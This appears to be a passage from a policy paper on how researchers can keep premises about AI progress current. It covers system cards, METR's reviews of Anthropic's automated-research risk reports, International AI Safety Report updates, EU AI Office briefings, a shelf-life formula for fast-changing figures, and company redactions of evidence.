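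A system card, in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests, can contain early evidence that appears nowhere else. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the card for Claude Opus 5.5 included an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up about six weeks before METR published its own, higher estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving.

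Companies' own risk reports need outside checking. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was a staff survey with too few participants and poorly framed questions. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A researcher who relied on the company to announce that crossing could have learned about it months late.

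The International AI Safety Report is broader and more careful than any of these. Its 2026 edition had over 100 expert contributors and an advisory panel nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. But the field moved faster than the report. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, a Transformer article by the report's writers, explains that reasoning models were new and their implications uncertain when the January 2025 edition appeared, and that by that autumn millions of people were using them every day.

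The International AI Safety Report has added shorter updates to its main report. *First key update* (2025), on capabilities and risks, came out on 15 October, nine months after the main report. A second update covered risk management and technical safeguards. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the second update found that the number of companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled in 2025, though nobody knew how well the frameworks worked. These reports are most useful for learning what experts agree on, and less useful for checking a number that changes every few months.

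The EU AI Office may have better information because it can demand documents from developers. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the office presented a review of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the AI Act's Advisory Forum on 16 November. The AI Board, where member states meet, heard a similar review two days later. The office's safety team had also briefed the Board at its second meeting, according to European Commission minutes. Uuk lists the topics of the November reviews but no findings, and expects the Board to meet again only in early March. If the office published even the main numbers from these reviews, researchers elsewhere could use them to test their premises.

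Forecasts show whether a premise is likely to last, but somebody has to score them afterwards. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) is an investor's annual survey that includes predictions, which Benaich grades the following year. Benaich counts the prediction that an open model would surpass OpenAI's o1 as fulfilled by DeepSeek-R1, but R1 scored three points below o1 on the ECI. Whether the forecast was right depends on the test, so a forecast used as a signpost should name its test in advance.

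Experts can also be wrong in the same direction. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up. METR then estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

The easiest check is to try the task on a current model, which can quickly disprove a claim that models cannot do it. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that they cannot, because the researcher may have used a poor scaffold or too little computation. Researchers should therefore record the model's name, the date, the tools and the budget with any failure, so that someone can repeat the test later.

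### Technical reviewers and expiry dates

People who train models can often spot an outdated premise before there is data showing that it is outdated. Erben and colleagues based much of their guidance on limited data and on informal conversations with employees of AI companies. They worked within a pool of 15 outside experts that ran from September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, to June 2025.

Reviewers are more useful when they are asked narrow questions. A reviewer who is asked "Is this paper technically sound?" is likely to give a general answer. A better question is "What share of training compute will go to reinforcement learning in two years, and what would make that estimate wrong by a factor of five?" The reviewer's answer can go into the entry as a signpost.

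Specialists at AI companies have the best information, but they also have a stake in the rules, as the computer industry did when it supplied forecasts for the MTOPS limits. A paper should therefore have at least one reviewer who does not work for a company the policy would affect. For questions that are expensive to answer, Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators pay for their own experiments, in which researchers remove one improvement at a time and measure how much efficiency is lost.

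Even a well-reviewed number needs an expiry date. If a quantity grows at a steady rate, a simple formula gives its shelf life:

shelf life in years = log(largest tolerable error) ÷ log(yearly growth)

Suppose an argument still works if a number is wrong by a factor of two. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.6-fold a year, so a figure for it goes out of date after five and a half months. The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling 13-fold a year, so a figure for that lasts just over three months. New AI computing capacity has been growing 2.5-fold a year, so a figure for that lasts about nine months. The training compute result is consistent with Erben and colleagues' advice to review the EU threshold twice a year.

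The formula works only for drift, so a paper also needs signposts that would show a premise has become outdated earlier than expected. Erben and colleagues similarly suggest that regulators be able to call an extra review when something unexpected happens.

The first page of a paper can list its version number, its load-bearing premises with their expiry dates, and the signposts that would prompt a new version. Old versions should stay available, because an auditor needs to see what the drafters of a law could have read. Later readers also need to know which version a paper cites. A paper that cites Ord's essay on inference scaling without a date could attribute to him the view of compute thresholds he held in February 2025, which he had softened by October.

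### What companies keep private

The best evidence about many premises exists only inside a few companies. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic provided data on pre-training, reinforcement learning and the compute used for each, along with test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. Figures like these could settle several of the signposts in the worked entry. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

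Including unreleased models can change conclusions about the rate of AI progress. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably have argued that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Adding Anthropic's internal models makes that much harder to argue and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7-fold to about 1.9-fold.

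The arrangement still gave outsiders more information than an ordinary company report would have. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk and say where Anthropic had redacted material and whether a finding depended on that material. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

In November, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report on the company. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, declining to give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

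Governments can demand more information from developers than researchers can. Uuk describes an open letter urging the EU to build the capacity to verify the compute and test results that developers report, since the AI Act's strictest duties depend on those developers' declarations. Erben and colleagues propose investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. Such a model could mean that the developer under-reported, or that compute no longer tracks capability as well as the regulator thought. The regulator would need the developer's records to find out which.

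Researchers without such powers can write signposts as yes-or-no questions that an auditor can answer. A company that won't publish how it divides its compute might still let METR confirm whether reinforcement learning now takes more than half. Until someone can answer, the entry should list the signpost as "unknown". If a researcher writes "not fired" instead, readers will take the company's silence as evidence that the premise still holds.
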